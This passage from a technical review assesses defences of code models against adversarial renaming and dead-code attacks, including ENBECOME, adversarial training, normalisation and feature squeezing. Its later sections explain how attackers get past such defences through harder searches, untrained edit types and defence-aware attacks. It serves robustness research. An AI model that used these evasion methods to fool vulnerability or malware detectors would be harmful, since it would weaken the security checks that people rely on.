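The attacker's choice can therefore influence every copy, including those in which ENBECOME has altered the identifier that the attacker renamed. The proof no longer limits how many votes the attack can change, and the published radii are not guarantees for the system that Han and colleagues tested. Heavier editing would leave fewer traces of the old name, but some of its characters may survive, and the length of the new name would still depend on the old one. Replacing each altered name with UNK, or with a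 random name chosen independently of the old one, would repair this step of the proof.

That repair would probably require retraining. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide random words in English texts and train the classifier on the altered texts. Hiding more words allows a larger certified radius but leaves the classifier fewer words to use. When they classified news by topic, hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median radius of one word, while hiding 90% gave 91.1% and five words.

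In sentiment analysis, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 49.6% with 90% hidden. Zeng and colleagues explain that a few words often carry the sentiment of a whole sentence, and the system usually hides them. A code model that depends on one or two informative names could lose accuracy in the same way. ENBECOME keeps its clean accuracy without retraining, perhaps partly because names such as `invQerse` remain readable.

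### When the correct votes depend on the changed names

Even with true masking, the ENBECOME formula would not be a proof, because it multiplies the overlap term by the vote share. This assumes that copies showing a changed name are no more likely than other copies to have the correct label, and an attacker can choose names that make that assumption false.

Suppose the model is right on every copy of the ten-identifier program except the one that keeps the tenth name, so the true vote share is 0.90. The attacker renames four of the other nine identifiers. The four copies that show a changed name had the correct label, so the attack could flip all of them. That would leave five correct copies out of ten, which is a tie, although the formula guaranteed a share of 0.504.

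In a larger program, the formula can certify a label that the attacker can change. If there are 20 identifiers, each copy keeps one, and 17 of the 20 possible copies are classified correctly, renaming eight identifiers could leave only nine correct copies, or 45%. The formula still gives $0.85 - 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.51$, a majority, even when both vote bounds equal the true share.

The multiplier comes from the work on text. Zeng and colleagues define it correctly, as the share of correct labels among the copies that show a changed word. They then approximate it with the overall vote share, having found that the two were close in tests. They chose the changed words in those tests at random, whereas an attacker would look for the words that the correct votes depend on. Han and colleagues present the approximation as a proven inequality. The older rule avoids the problem by subtracting the whole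 of $\beta$, but this gives a smaller radius.

### Results on CodeBERT

The experiments measure how well voting works in practice, regardless of whether the proof holds. Han and colleagues used CodeBERT to compare ENBECOME with RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other styles, and SPACE, which perturbs the vectors of names during training. The table gives clean accuracy and then the success rates of three attacks.

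| Task and measure | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, clean accuracy | 61.86% | 63.40% | 64.23% | 62.15% |
| MHM succeeds | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| ALERT succeeds | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| CODA succeeds | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clone detection, clean accuracy | 96.72% | 97.30% | 97.05% | 96.72% |
| MHM succeeds | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
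| ALERT succeeds | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| CODA succeeds | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

In defect detection, ENBECOME reduced the average success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%, compared with 21.77% for RoPGen and 27.29% for SPACE. In clone detection, it reduced the average from 21.51% to 1.33%, compared with 12.47% for SPACE. The paper reports RoPGen's clone-detection average as 3.52%, but the three entries average 5.54%. ENBECOME has the lowest rate in every row, so the mistake does not change the ranking.

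Random renaming with a majority vote changed accuracy on clean code only slightly. The abstract reports a 0.29-point drop in defect detection accuracy, but the table shows a 0.29-point rise. In a separate test on 1,000 programs, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%.

CODA changes loops and branches as well as names, but ENBECOME does not change the code's structure. It still stopped most of CODA's examples, perhaps because many of them needed both kinds of edit to work. The certificate would not cover structural edits even if the proof were sound.

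Light editing was enough to disrupt most of the adversarial examples. In the test on 1,000 programs, a perturbation rate of 0.3 cut ALERT's success rate from 47.0% to 10.2%, and a rate of 1.0 cut it only slightly further, to 9.1%. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 did not lower the success rate, which was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with 10,000.

On two other datasets, the attack success rate fell from 32.10% to 1.93% for Open Judge and from 81.53% to 17.12% for CodeChef. Clean accuracy on CodeChef fell by 4.26 points, so the loss in accuracy is not always negligible.

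### Time per program

ENBECOME needs no training but runs the model 100 times for every program. The table gives times for defect detection. Preparation time covers training for RoPGen and SPACE, and for ENBECOME it covers making altered copies of 1,000 test programs.

| Defence | Preparation | Inference per program |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 2,240 s | 0.015 s |
| RoPGen | 141,010 s | 0.010 s |
| ENBECOME | 1,328 s | 0.724 s |

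The comparison of preparation times is too favourable to ENBECOME, because SPACE and RoPGen train only once, while ENBECOME needs new copies of every program. Making the copies takes about 1.3 seconds per program, which brings the total time per program to about 2.05 seconds. At these rates, SPACE takes less total time after about 1,100 programs, and RoPGen after about 69,000. A company that regularly scans a large codebase would soon pass both figures. In clone detection, where the model reads two methods at once, inference alone took 1.535 seconds.

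A two-second delay is acceptable for an occasional check, but the cost of 100 queries per program could be a larger obstacle for a customer who pays a commercial provider for each query.

### StarCoder and CodeLlama

Han and colleagues also tested ENBECOME on other models, including two code LLMs, using ALERT's adversarial examples for defect detection.

| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with | ALERT succeeds, without → with | Mean radius |
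|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% → 63.10% | 79.11% → 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% → 63.61% | 77.88% → 13.32% | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14% → 49.01% | 86.54% → 30.04% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% → 45.75% | 68.74% → 28.65% | 1.02 |

The success rate fell by 40 to 65 points on every model, so the effect is not limited to CodeBERT. But even without an attack, StarCoder and CodeLlama were about as accurate as random guessing on this yes-or-no question. A stable answer from such a model is of little use, and the experiment does not show how voting would affect a code LLM that can do the task.

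### Stored examples and new searches

The low success rates come from static attacks. Han and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of a prepared set of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies, and they describe no new search against the voting system. (The definition appears to include every test program, but a system that errs on 38% of unmodified programs would hardly err on only 8.74% of attacked ones. The rates presumably count only programs that the model got right before the attack.)

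Stored examples are an easy test for this defence, as they were for CodeDenoise, because random edits often undo an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed. An attacker who knew about the vote could continue until most of the altered copies had the wrong label. However, at 0.724 seconds per query, ALERT's usual 1,900 or so queries would take about 23 minutes per program, or 16 days for 1,000 programs. The time required may deter some attackers, but it also makes the defence harder for researchers to evaluate.

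Results on text suggest that a new search would succeed much more often. When Zeng and colleagues ran three attacks against their own voting system on news texts, the attacks succeeded on 39.6%, 53.9% and 36.0% of the texts, compared with 83.2%, 71.8% and 65.0% without the defence. Voting on masked copies gave protection in those tests, but far less than ENBECOME's single-digit rates would suggest.

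Some of that protection may come from disrupting the attack's search. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the model's scores instead of counting votes, the attacks' success rates rose to 52.1%, 66.1% and 45.4%. They warn that a majority vote can mislead attacks that follow small changes in the score. A change that makes the model slightly less confident on every copy may not alter any votes, so the search gets no sign of progress.

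*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports a similar problem with random masking. The masked model resisted attacks best when it drew a single random copy and became more vulnerable as it drew more. With one copy, the model's answer can change from query to query, which makes the attacker's search unreliable. Averaging over more copies gives the attacker a steadier signal. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from obstructing the attack rather than from improving the model. ENBECOME's results with 100 and 10,000 copies do not show whether the same is true for code, because they come from stored examples, which do not change in response to the model's answers.

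## What the defences cost on unmodified code

In Han and colleagues' main experiment, random renaming with a majority vote changed CodeBERT's clean accuracy in defect detection by only 0.29 points. Other defences' effects on unmodified code range from a loss of 17 points to a gain of more than 7, but these figures come from different models, tasks and test sets. Yefet and colleagues tested both families of defence on one model, code2vec, against one attack, DAMP, so their results are easier to compare.

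### Eight defences on code2vec

The test programs came from 300 Java projects that were not in the training data. Yefet and colleagues kept only the methods that had a variable to rename and that the original code2vec named correctly, so the undefended model has an F1 of 100 on them. The table gives F1 on unmodified programs and robustness to four attacks, two untargeted and two that try to make the model predict the name `run`.

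| Defence | Clean F1 | Renaming | Renaming, target `run` | Dead code | Dead code, target `run` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00% | 51.52% | 22.83% | 77.63% |
| Masking at test time only | 79.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training without names | 90.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% | 95.76% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% | 99.98% |
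| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% | 56.64% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56% | 45.78% | 31.13% | 94.55% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98.00 | 3.18% | 40.48% | 20.01% | 94.04% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 98.99 | 2.61% | 32.48% | 19.64% | 68.58% |

Masking, which replaces every variable with UNK, lowers performance by 20 points if the model was trained only on ordinary code, but by less than 10 if it was also trained on masked code. Without masked training data, a model learns to rely on variable names, and a program full of UNKs is unlike anything it was trained on. PDBERT suffered from the same kind of mismatch in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* when its test programs had no line breaks.

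The 100% robustness holds only for attacks that work through variable names. An attacker could still rewrite a loop or insert a call to a misleadingly named method, and the experiment included neither.

Outlier detection, which masks only the variable that fits in worst with the others, kept almost all of the model's F1 on unmodified code and needed no retraining. It beat adversarial training both on unmodified code and against untargeted renaming.

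For adversarial training, Yefet and colleagues used a composite loss that gave equal weight to each training program and a renamed version of it. A single step of the untargeted attack chose the new name. This made training about three times slower, which matters for a dataset of more than 16 million methods.

The resulting model's precision on clean code was 98.09%, almost the same as with outlier detection, but its recall was lower, at 92.96% compared with 97.75%. Its errors were therefore mostly words missing from method names, and it rarely added wrong ones. Suggesting `indexOf` instead of `indexOfTarget` is a fairly mild mistake for a naming tool.

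Adversarial training also protected more evenly against targeted attacks. Across ten target names, its lowest robustness to renaming was 78.17%, for `init`, while outlier detection's was 60.27%, for `load`. When the attacker inserted dead code instead, adversarial training stopped at least 99.97% of attacks for every target, while outlier detection made the model slightly less robust for `load` than it was with no defence (85.28% compared with 86.65%).

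Yefet and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning by training the model for one more pass through the training set, using only adversarial versions of the programs. F1 on unmodified code fell to 85.12, lower than that of the model trained without variable names, and robustness to renaming rose only to 13.59%. Robustness to dead code that targeted `run` fell from 77.63% to 56.64%, so the attack succeeded almost twice as often.

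The likely cause is that the last pass included no original programs, so nothing stopped the model from losing what it had learned about ordinary code. *Vulnerable Code Search* reports a similar effect on a search model. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples alone cut its performance on unmodified code to less than half, while mixing in original programs kept it high. Teams that fine-tune should therefore include both original programs and adversarial examples.

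Limiting the vocabulary to 50,000 or 100,000 names lowered F1 on unmodified code only slightly, but left the model easier to fool by renaming than the undefended one. With 10,000 names, this F1 was only about two points higher than with no variable names, and robustness to untargeted renaming was 6.56%, compared with 100% without them.

### Gains that the test could not show

Because the test set contains only programs that the original model got right, a defence can lower the score on it but not raise it. Suppose a model names 600 of 1,000 methods correctly. After adversarial training, it gets 570 of those 600 right, along with 50 of the 400 it used to get wrong. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 62% on all 1,000 methods, but falls from 100% to 95% on the filtered test set.

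Retraining without any defence can also lower the filtered score, because two models trained on the same data make somewhat different mistakes. This effect seems small. Yefet and colleagues trained the model with 100,000 names from scratch, and it lost only 1.01 points, including any loss from the smaller vocabulary. Adversarial training itself therefore probably caused most of the five-point loss on these programs. Its effect on programs that the original model got wrong is unknown, and a defence could well help there. CodeDenoise, for example, corrected about a fifth of its models' errors by changing names.

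### How common attacks must be to justify the cost

As with the repair instructions for GPT-4, the share $p$ of incoming programs that an attacker has edited determines whether a defence is worth its cost. If $A$ is a model's clean score and $R$ its robustness, the share of correct answers is roughly

$$A \, \bigl(1 - p\,(1 - R)\bigr)$$

The next table applies this to untargeted renaming. It treats F1 as if it were the percentage of correct answers, so the results are approximate.

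| Share of programs attacked | No defence | Outlier detection | Adversarial training | Training without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| 50% | 53.0 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 90.4 |

On these figures, the undefended model does best when fewer than about 3% of programs are adversarial, outlier detection does best between about 3% and 30%, and training without names does best above that. The 30% threshold assumes that the attacker does not know about the outlier detector. If the attacker did know, training without names would become the better choice at a lower rate of attack.

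### Adjusting a detector

In outlier detection, an operator can adjust the balance between accuracy and protection by changing the threshold $\sigma$, without retraining. Yefet and colleagues tried a range of values on validation data. At low thresholds, the model was almost as robust as with every variable masked, but its F1 on unmodified code fell. At high thresholds, the detector almost never triggered, so the model was as accurate and as vulnerable as the original. They chose 2.7, which lies between these extremes.

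*Evaluate-and-Purify* measures a similar trade-off for a language model that scores how natural a program's names look on a scale from 1 to 5. Programs with low scores go to a second model for repair. The researchers scored 1,000 unmodified programs for each of three tasks. The table gives the share that the system would wrongly flag at each threshold.

| Scores flagged | Clone detection | Code summarisation | Vulnerability detection |
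|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 2.23% | 0.58% |
| 1 or 2 | 6.07% | 9.47% | 3.91% |
| 1 to 3 | 15.44% | 16.76% | 7.29% |
| 1 to 4 | 64.30% | 60.52% | 62.27% |

They recommend flagging scores of 1 and 2, since most of their adversarial examples scored no higher. Extending this to 3 would roughly double the false alarms, and extending it to 4 would flag most ordinary programs. After a false alarm, the code model may still give the right answer on the repaired program, but the repair always takes time. Clean accuracy can fall only on programs that the system flags.

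### When names or style carry the answer

A defence that makes a model ignore some feature of a program should reduce accuracy on unmodified code the most when the correct label depends on that feature. Method naming is an extreme case, because programmers tend to use the same words for a method and its variables. Suppose a model must predict the name `isAdmin` for a method that takes a parameter called `admin` and returns `users.contains(admin)`. If the defence masks the parameter's name, the model can still tell that the method looks something up in a list of users, but nothing left in the code suggests the word "admin".

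*When Names Disappear* (2025) measures how much language models rely on names when they summarise code. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with the original names and with meaningless replacements.

| Task and benchmark | Original names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a class, ClassEval | 87.3 | 58.7 |
| Summarise a method, ClassEval | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Summarise a method, LiveCodeBench | 73.4 | 70.1 |

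The loss from masking was more than 20 points on ClassEval but only about 3 on LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems. The purpose of contest code is often clear from its algorithm. One function got the same summary, about turning a string into a palindrome, whether or not the researchers had renamed its variables. The loss therefore depends on the code as well as the task. It also depends on the model. On ClassEval's classes, DeepSeek V3 lost 11 points and GPT-4o lost 29.

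Code search depends on names too, because a query and a relevant program often share words. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, replaces identifiers with neutral or random names. With these names, performance dropped sharply for every model tested. The models also needed the definitions of helper functions, because the functions' names no longer indicated what they did. Masking names can therefore require giving the model more code as input.

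None of these models had been retrained on code without names, so the results are closer to test-time masking. Retraining might recover part of the loss, as it did for code2vec. Which names a defence removes also matters. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* notes that function names often summarise what a piece of code does, while local variables describe intermediate values. Yefet and colleagues masked variables but not the names of called methods, which may be one reason code2vec still reached an F1 of 90.40.

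In authorship attribution, the label depends on style, which many semantics-preserving transformations change. Normalisation and adversarial training therefore both remove useful clues. In the FastNorm experiment, they lowered the recurrent network's clean accuracy by about 10 and 12 points respectively.

### When edited copies improve the model

Adversarial training also gives the model more labelled programs, and copies with renamed identifiers weaken accidental links between names and labels. The extra programs should help most when the training set is small and the label does not depend on the edited feature.

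The amount of data may explain why adversarial training raised clean F1 for Ramakrishnan and colleagues but lowered it for code2vec, although both tested method naming. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 150,000 programs per dataset, while code2vec's dataset is about 100 times larger and already contains many different names. Code2vec's filtered test set would also have hidden any gains. Nobody has tested these explanations by training one model on different amounts of data and measuring its clean accuracy on a full test set.

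Adding a small number of adversarial examples to a large training set appears to change performance on unmodified code very little. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tests fine-tuning on the original training data plus adversarial examples from several attacks. For code summarisation, the fine-tuning set had about 165,000 original programs and at most 11,000 adversarial ones. The table gives BLEU scores on unmodified code for fine-tuning with examples from BeamAttack, which searches for new identifier names.

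| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.75 | 18.91 |
| CodeGPT | 19.68 | 19.70 |
| CodeT5 | 20.40 | 20.45 |

All three scores rose, but by amounts too small to matter. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers made the adversarial examples from part of the test set. If the clean scores include that part, the models had already trained on edited versions of some test programs.

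*RoMA* (2025) compares models that identify who made a piece of malware from its raw bytes. Two models trained without adversarial training were more accurate on unmodified files than most of the adversarially trained ones. The exception was RoMA's own model, which combines adversarial training with a term that encourages consistent outputs and had the highest accuracy on unmodified files. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the training method as well as the data, though these models read bytes rather than source code.

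### Normalisation in vulnerability detection

Names should matter less in vulnerability detection, because renaming a variable does not fix a buffer overflow. Removing names might even improve a detector. Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection*, using C and C++ functions from real projects. Their tool, SCoPE, deletes comments and replaces variable and function names with generic ones. This also shortens the code, so more of a long function fits into the model's input.

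One paper reports an F1 of 66% with normalisation, compared with 47% for its baseline, but normalisation may account for little of that difference. Its dataset also excludes duplicate and faulty entries and contains equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions. The 47% matches the published score of NatGen, an older model tested on data in which vulnerable functions were rare. On a balanced set, random guessing would score about 50%.

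Some of the faulty entries were pairs of functions with identical code but different names, one labelled vulnerable and the other not. A model that reads names can memorise both labels, but a model that reads normalised code must get one of them wrong. Part of the clean accuracy that models appear to lose through normalisation may therefore have come from memorising wrong labels.

Normalising real code is also unreliable. SCoPE had errors processing 62,239 of about 330,000 functions (19%) because they contained macros, which the C preprocessor expands before compilation.

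In his master's thesis at the Polytechnic of Porto, *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves (2025) compared adversarial fine-tuning with and without normalisation. He started from the earlier study's 1.23-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 model, which had already been trained on normalised code. He made the adversarial examples with SCoPE2, a new version of the tool, which replaced function names and about half of the variable names, inserted dead code, swapped operators, rewrote constants and turned `for` loops into `while` loops. He fine-tuned the model on these programs with LoRA.

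| Model | Test programs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unattacked, with generic names | 66% | 66% |
| Original | Attacked | 60% | 59% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Attacked | 65% | 65% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned, with normalisation | Attacked, then given generic names | 64% | 63% |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss from the edits, and adding normalisation lowered F1 by two points. Gonçalves accepts this reduction in exchange for immunity to renaming. The difference could also be due to chance, since with only about 1,000 test programs, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. If it is real, the order of training may be responsible. The last stage used programs that still had some of their original names, so fully normalised code again differed slightly from what the model had most recently been trained on.

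The thesis doesn't show how either defence affects accuracy on unmodified code. It gives no score for the fine-tuned model on unattacked programs, so fine-tuning may have lowered accuracy on them without the tests showing it. The "clean" baseline already had generic names, so the thesis has no comparison with a model given the original names.

The attack was also fairly weak, because SCoPE2 applied a fixed list of edits and did not search for the most harmful ones. Heavier editing did more damage. Among the programs that differed most from their originals, up to 60% changed the fine-tuned model's prediction. (This counts every changed prediction, including any that went from wrong to right.)

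Normalisation is clearly faster. SCoPE2 removed the comments and replaced the names in 1,000 functions in six seconds on four processor cores, compared with 3 minutes 42 seconds for the original SCoPE. That adds about 6 milliseconds per function, while ENBECOME's 100 runs of CodeBERT took more than 700 milliseconds.

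## How attacks get past the defences

Losing accuracy on unmodified code is worthwhile only if the protection lasts. An attacker can get past a defence by using a kind of edit it doesn't cover, by searching harder for a successful edit than the researchers did, or by tailoring the attack to the defence. Few published tests check for all three.

### Edits that training left out

Researchers often test adversarial fine-tuning with the same attack that supplied the training examples. Tian and colleagues also tested it with other attacks. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five tasks, which gave 15 models, and repeated the fine-tuning with examples from each of three attacks. CARROT renames identifiers and inserts dead code, ALERT only renames variables, and CODA changes both structure and names. To keep training and test programs apart, they attacked one half of each test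 set to get training examples and the other half to get test examples.

The table gives the share of test examples that the fine-tuned models classified correctly, averaged over the 15 models.

| Fine-tuned on | CARROT's examples | ALERT's examples | CODA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40% | 51.56% | 49.65% |
| ALERT | 46.57% | 58.94% | 58.15% |
| CODA | 62.19% | 65.67% | 73.95% |

Training on one attack gave some protection against the others. Models trained on ALERT's renames did almost as well on CODA's examples as on ALERT's own, even though CODA also changes code structure, such as loops, and ALERT does not. This is probably because CODA depends mostly on renaming. Against CodeBERT, the full CODA attack succeeded on 73.04% of programs, compared with 62.73% without structural edits and 35.14% without renaming.

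The averages don't show the large differences between models. For GraphCodeBERT in clone detection, training on CODA's examples corrected 92.97% of CODA's test examples, while training on CARROT's corrected only 35.71%. For the same model in vulnerability prediction, no training set corrected more than 34.02% of any attack's test examples, even when the training and test examples came from the same attack.

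*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper contrast with an attack called GraphCodeAttack. The attack looks for syntax-tree fragments that are much more common in programs with one predicted label than in the rest. A language model turns these fragments into concrete code, which the attack inserts as dead code (code that never runs). The next table gives the share of adversarial examples that the fine-tuned models classified correctly in authorship attribution.

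| Model | Fine-tuned on | CARROT's examples | ALERT's examples | GraphCodeAttack's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | CARROT | 25.3% | 81.0% | 29.2% |
| CodeBERT | ALERT | 67.8% | 87.4% | 60.7% |
| CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 37.9% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | CARROT | 0.0% | 51.4% | 1.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 2.5% | 96.2% | 2.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 2.5% | 91.4% | 41.4% |

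After training on ALERT's renames, GraphCodeBERT classified 96.2% of ALERT's examples correctly but only 2.7% of examples with inserted code. Testing it on ALERT alone would have made it look almost fully protected. Some examples are hard to learn from even when training and testing use the same attack. GraphCodeBERT got none of CARROT's examples right after training on CARROT. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CARROT's renames are harder to defend against because nothing requires them to look natural.

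The other two tasks show no such contrast. In clone detection, the models scored at least 90% for every combination of training and test attack. In vulnerability prediction, they classified between 57.8% and 60.5% of the dead-code examples correctly, whether or not they had trained on inserted dead code.

Training on renames can also protect a model well against inserted code. When Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec on renamed programs, its robustness to an inserted unused variable rose from 22.83% to 99.33%. Renaming a variable and inserting an unused one both put one misleading name into the program, so a model that relies less on any single name resists both. GraphCodeAttack inserts whole statements, which can also change a program's apparent structure and style. Protection seems to carry over when two edits exploit the same weakness, even if the edits look different.

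The two cross-attack studies tested the fine-tuned models on stored examples that had fooled the original models, and did not search for new ones after fine-tuning. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, all three attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so many of the stored examples probably lie just across the original model's decision boundary. Almost any retraining moves that boundary, and the model could then classify some of them correctly. Neither study includes a model fine-tuned again on the original programs alone, which would show how many examples stop working by chance. The tables are therefore good evidence of gaps in protection, such as the 2.7%, but weaker evidence that a model with a high score is safe.

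### Searching harder

The effect of a stronger search is easiest to see with images, because an attacker can strengthen an image attack gradually. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) did this against Xu and colleagues' detector, which flags an image if squeezing it changes the model's prediction too much.

Their attacks make a small change to the image while minimising a penalty:

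$$\max\left(\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z_j(x)$ is the model's raw score for class $j$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The penalty falls until the score for $t$ exceeds the highest score among the other classes by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, it stops falling as soon as the two scores are equal.

A large lead helps the attacker because it can survive squeezing. Suppose there are two classes and squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead by 15. With $\kappa = 10$, the lead falls from 10 to −5, so the prediction becomes correct again and the detector's score is about 1.99 out of 2. With $\kappa = 20$, the lead falls from 20 to 5, so the prediction stays wrong and the score is about 0.01.

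Sharma and Chen tested 100 random images from each dataset. The table shows the share of untargeted attacks that fooled the model and passed the detector. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD is a variant that also limits the sum of the changes to all pixels. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | $\kappa$ | C&W succeeds | Size of C&W change | EAD succeeds |
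|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% |

Xu and colleagues used $\kappa = 10$, where C&W never succeeds on MNIST. At $\kappa = 40$, the same attack succeeds 87% of the time. This requires a larger change to the image, almost twice the size on MNIST and ten times the size on CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 70$. Sharma and Chen judge the visual distortion to be minimal and print samples for comparison. The attacks did not use any knowledge of the detector's design.

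An attacker cannot make a rename slightly larger. The counterpart for code is to try more candidates or to allow more edits in a row. If leaving the program alone counts as an edit, every program that an attacker can reach in $k$ edits is also reachable in $k+1$, so

$$\max_{q \in Q^{k}} J(\theta, q(c), y) \;\le\; \max_{q \in Q^{k+1}} J(\theta, q(c), y)$$

Raising the limit can make the worst case worse but never better, because it permits more programs. A larger query budget lets the attacker examine more of the permitted programs and get closer to the true worst case, but it doesn't change which programs are permitted.

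An attack's budget can greatly affect its success rate. CODA takes its names and structural changes from a set of reference programs, and Tian and colleagues varied the size of that set. The table shows CODA's success rate on undefended models, averaged over the five tasks.

| Reference programs | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.08% | 31.84% | 27.05% |
| 4 | 46.33% | 46.46% | 43.71% |
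| 16 | 61.07% | 60.40% | 58.19% |
| 64 | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |
| 128 | 76.38% | 74.93% | 73.25% |

CodeBERT's apparent robustness falls from about 72% with one reference program to about 24% with 128, for the same model and kinds of edit. The drops get smaller as the set grows but have not quite stopped at 128.

DAMP had a much smaller search budget, trying at most six names per program in the code2vec experiments. Yefet and colleagues write that a wider and deeper search would succeed more often, and that a search took a few seconds at most. An attacker with one program to disguise could easily run a larger search. Yefet and colleagues also varied the budget by model. DAMP took up to three steps against the graph network GGNN but needed ten against GNN-FiLM to come close to its success on the other models. The gap in robustness between the two graph networks would probably have been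 wider with equal budgets.

Attacks also do more damage to defended models when they search longer or make more changes. The F1 of the adversarially trained seq2seq model kept falling as the five-edit attack tried more sequences, and the tree search succeeded more often against RoPGen when it could use five transformations instead of three. Against CodeDenoise and ENBECOME, an attacker could do the equivalent of raising $\kappa$ by searching until the wrong label is stable.

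A limit on the number of queries hinders only attackers who search on the target model. *Vulnerable Code Search* compares two attacks on Voyage-code-3, a commercial search model, using 1,000 pairs of a search query and an unrelated program. CodeAttack, which repeatedly queries the target, made about 10.8 million calls and raised the similarity between search query and program by an average of 5.18 points, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The paper's own attack searched on the small open model CodeT5+, made only 1,000 calls to Voyage-code-3, and raised similarity by 28.03 points.

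The same paper's attack gained most of its effect in the first few rounds of searching. Going from five rounds to ten raised the average similarity by less than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This is good evidence that more rounds of the same search would add little, but it doesn't rule out a better search. These results are for models without a defence.

### Images that stay adversarial after squeezing

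An attacker who knows the defence can search for inputs that fool the model even with the defence in place. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tried this against feature squeezing. They took 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept those that the model classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each that would still fool the model after squeezing.

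Reducing the number of shades hinders the attack because rounding keeps the output constant over small changes in the input, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the search. He et al. therefore ran the search on the model without the rounding step, but tested every intermediate image with rounding included. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change.

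For the complete detector, the attack used gradients from two copies of the model, one given the image and the other its smoothed version. It kept an image only if the model misclassified it and the detector's score, with rounding included, stayed below 0.3076, a threshold Xu and colleagues used for MNIST. The attack succeeded on every image against every defence in the table, which lists the average size of the change to the image.

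| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer shades (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (3×3 for MNIST, 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing gave no protection. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 filter made the attack easier, requiring an average change of 0.612. Reducing the number of shades forced the attacker to make larger changes, but He and colleagues still describe these as small. On MNIST, getting past the combined detector required a change only 23% larger than getting past the one-bit reduction alone.

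The detector gave adversarial CIFAR-10 images an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unmodified images, so it rated the adversarial images as slightly more normal. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch a typical adversarial image would also reject many unmodified ones.

The table's figure of 0.945 for the reduction in shades alone on CIFAR-10 is probably not the smallest change that can fool that defence, only the smallest that the search found. Fooling the combined detector took a smaller change, and an image that passes the detector will usually fool the reduction too, because it gets nearly the same prediction with and without it. He and colleagues also tried a second method of searching through rounded images. With that method, fooling the defence on one-bit MNIST images took an average change of 7.49 instead of 3.86, so the defence would have seemed about twice as strong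 if they had used no other.

Adding more defences of the same sort helped little. He et al. combined three separately designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average change needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors shared weaknesses, although unevenly. Of the images built to evade one detector, 96% also evaded another, while only 21% of images built to evade the second also evaded the first. Combining a filter for odd names with a check that code looks natural could have the same problem, because both look for names that don't fit.

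### Names that a filter accepts

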